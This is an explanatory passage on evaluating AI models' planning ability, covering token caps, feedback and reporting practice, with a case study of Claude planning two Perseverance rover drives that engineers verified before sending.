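Failures are better evidence of inability when the success rate stops rising well before the token cap. Even then, the test's other rules may be the cause. McFadyen and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long texts among the factors that can cause a false plateau. In Apple's tests, the models left most of their tokens unused, so raising the cap alone would probably have changed little. A different procedure, such as asking the model to continue or telling it that an answer was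 wrong, might have helped.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a deployed model will succeed because it succeeded with a huge token budget. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million and a delivery company plans thousands of rounds a day. An attempt with 50 million tokens would cost $100 per round, which the company won't pay. If it allows 20,000 tokens and one attempt per round, it needs to know how often the model succeeds under those limits.

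Feedback can make the difference larger. A model that learns after every submission whether it was right can keep guessing, and on a multiple-choice question it would always find the right answer by elimination. (McFadyen and colleagues left such questions out.) In deployment, it gets this feedback only where a reliable check exists. Results at large token budgets still matter for assessing misuse, because a well-funded attacker may pay for many tokens and can often see whether an attack worked.

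### Two drives on Mars

Anthropic's Claude models planned two drives for the Perseverance rover in December 2025. According to JPL, the AI used orbital photographs and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then drew a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work and usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

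Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude wrote the rover's drive commands. Before sending them to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to check that the commands were compatible with the flight software. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, and it also compared possible paths itself as it drove.

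The drives were real deployments, and the engineers' check served the same purpose as VAL does for formal plans. But a compatibility check doesn't show whether another route would have been shorter or safer, and JPL gives no comparison with a human planner's route. Two successes out of two are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. They are evidence about the whole process, including the engineers' checks and the rover's own steering, rather than about how often Claude's first draft would have been safe to drive.

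### What an evaluation should state

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and describing the rules of the test. A report on a model that writes plans might include a table like this invented one, which covers 200 delivery problems.

| Token cap per attempt | Valid plan, one attempt | Valid plan within five attempts | Median cost relative to best known |
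| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30% | 52% | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 55% | 71% | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 73% | 1.14 |

The report should say which tokens the cap covers. McFadyen and colleagues count both input and output tokens, so 100 calls that each process 100,000 tokens of earlier text use 10 million tokens. Apple's 64,000-token cap covered only output, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The report should also state any limits on tool calls and time.

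It should also name the validator and state whether the model received its verdicts or they were used only for scoring. The third column applies only if something can pick a valid plan out of the five. Without such a check, the company would have to use the first plan and accept the rate in the second column. Someone should also confirm that every problem has a solution, a step that would have prevented the trouble with River Crossing.

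With a larger budget, the model may solve harder problems, and its plans for those may be further from the best known plans. The last column should therefore include plan costs only from problems that the model solved at every budget.

A company that allows 10,000 tokens and one attempt should expect valid plans for 30% of its problems. The bottom row is the best starting point for judging the most the model can do. Ten times the tokens added only 2 or 3 percentage points there, so the remaining failures probably have a cause other than the cap.
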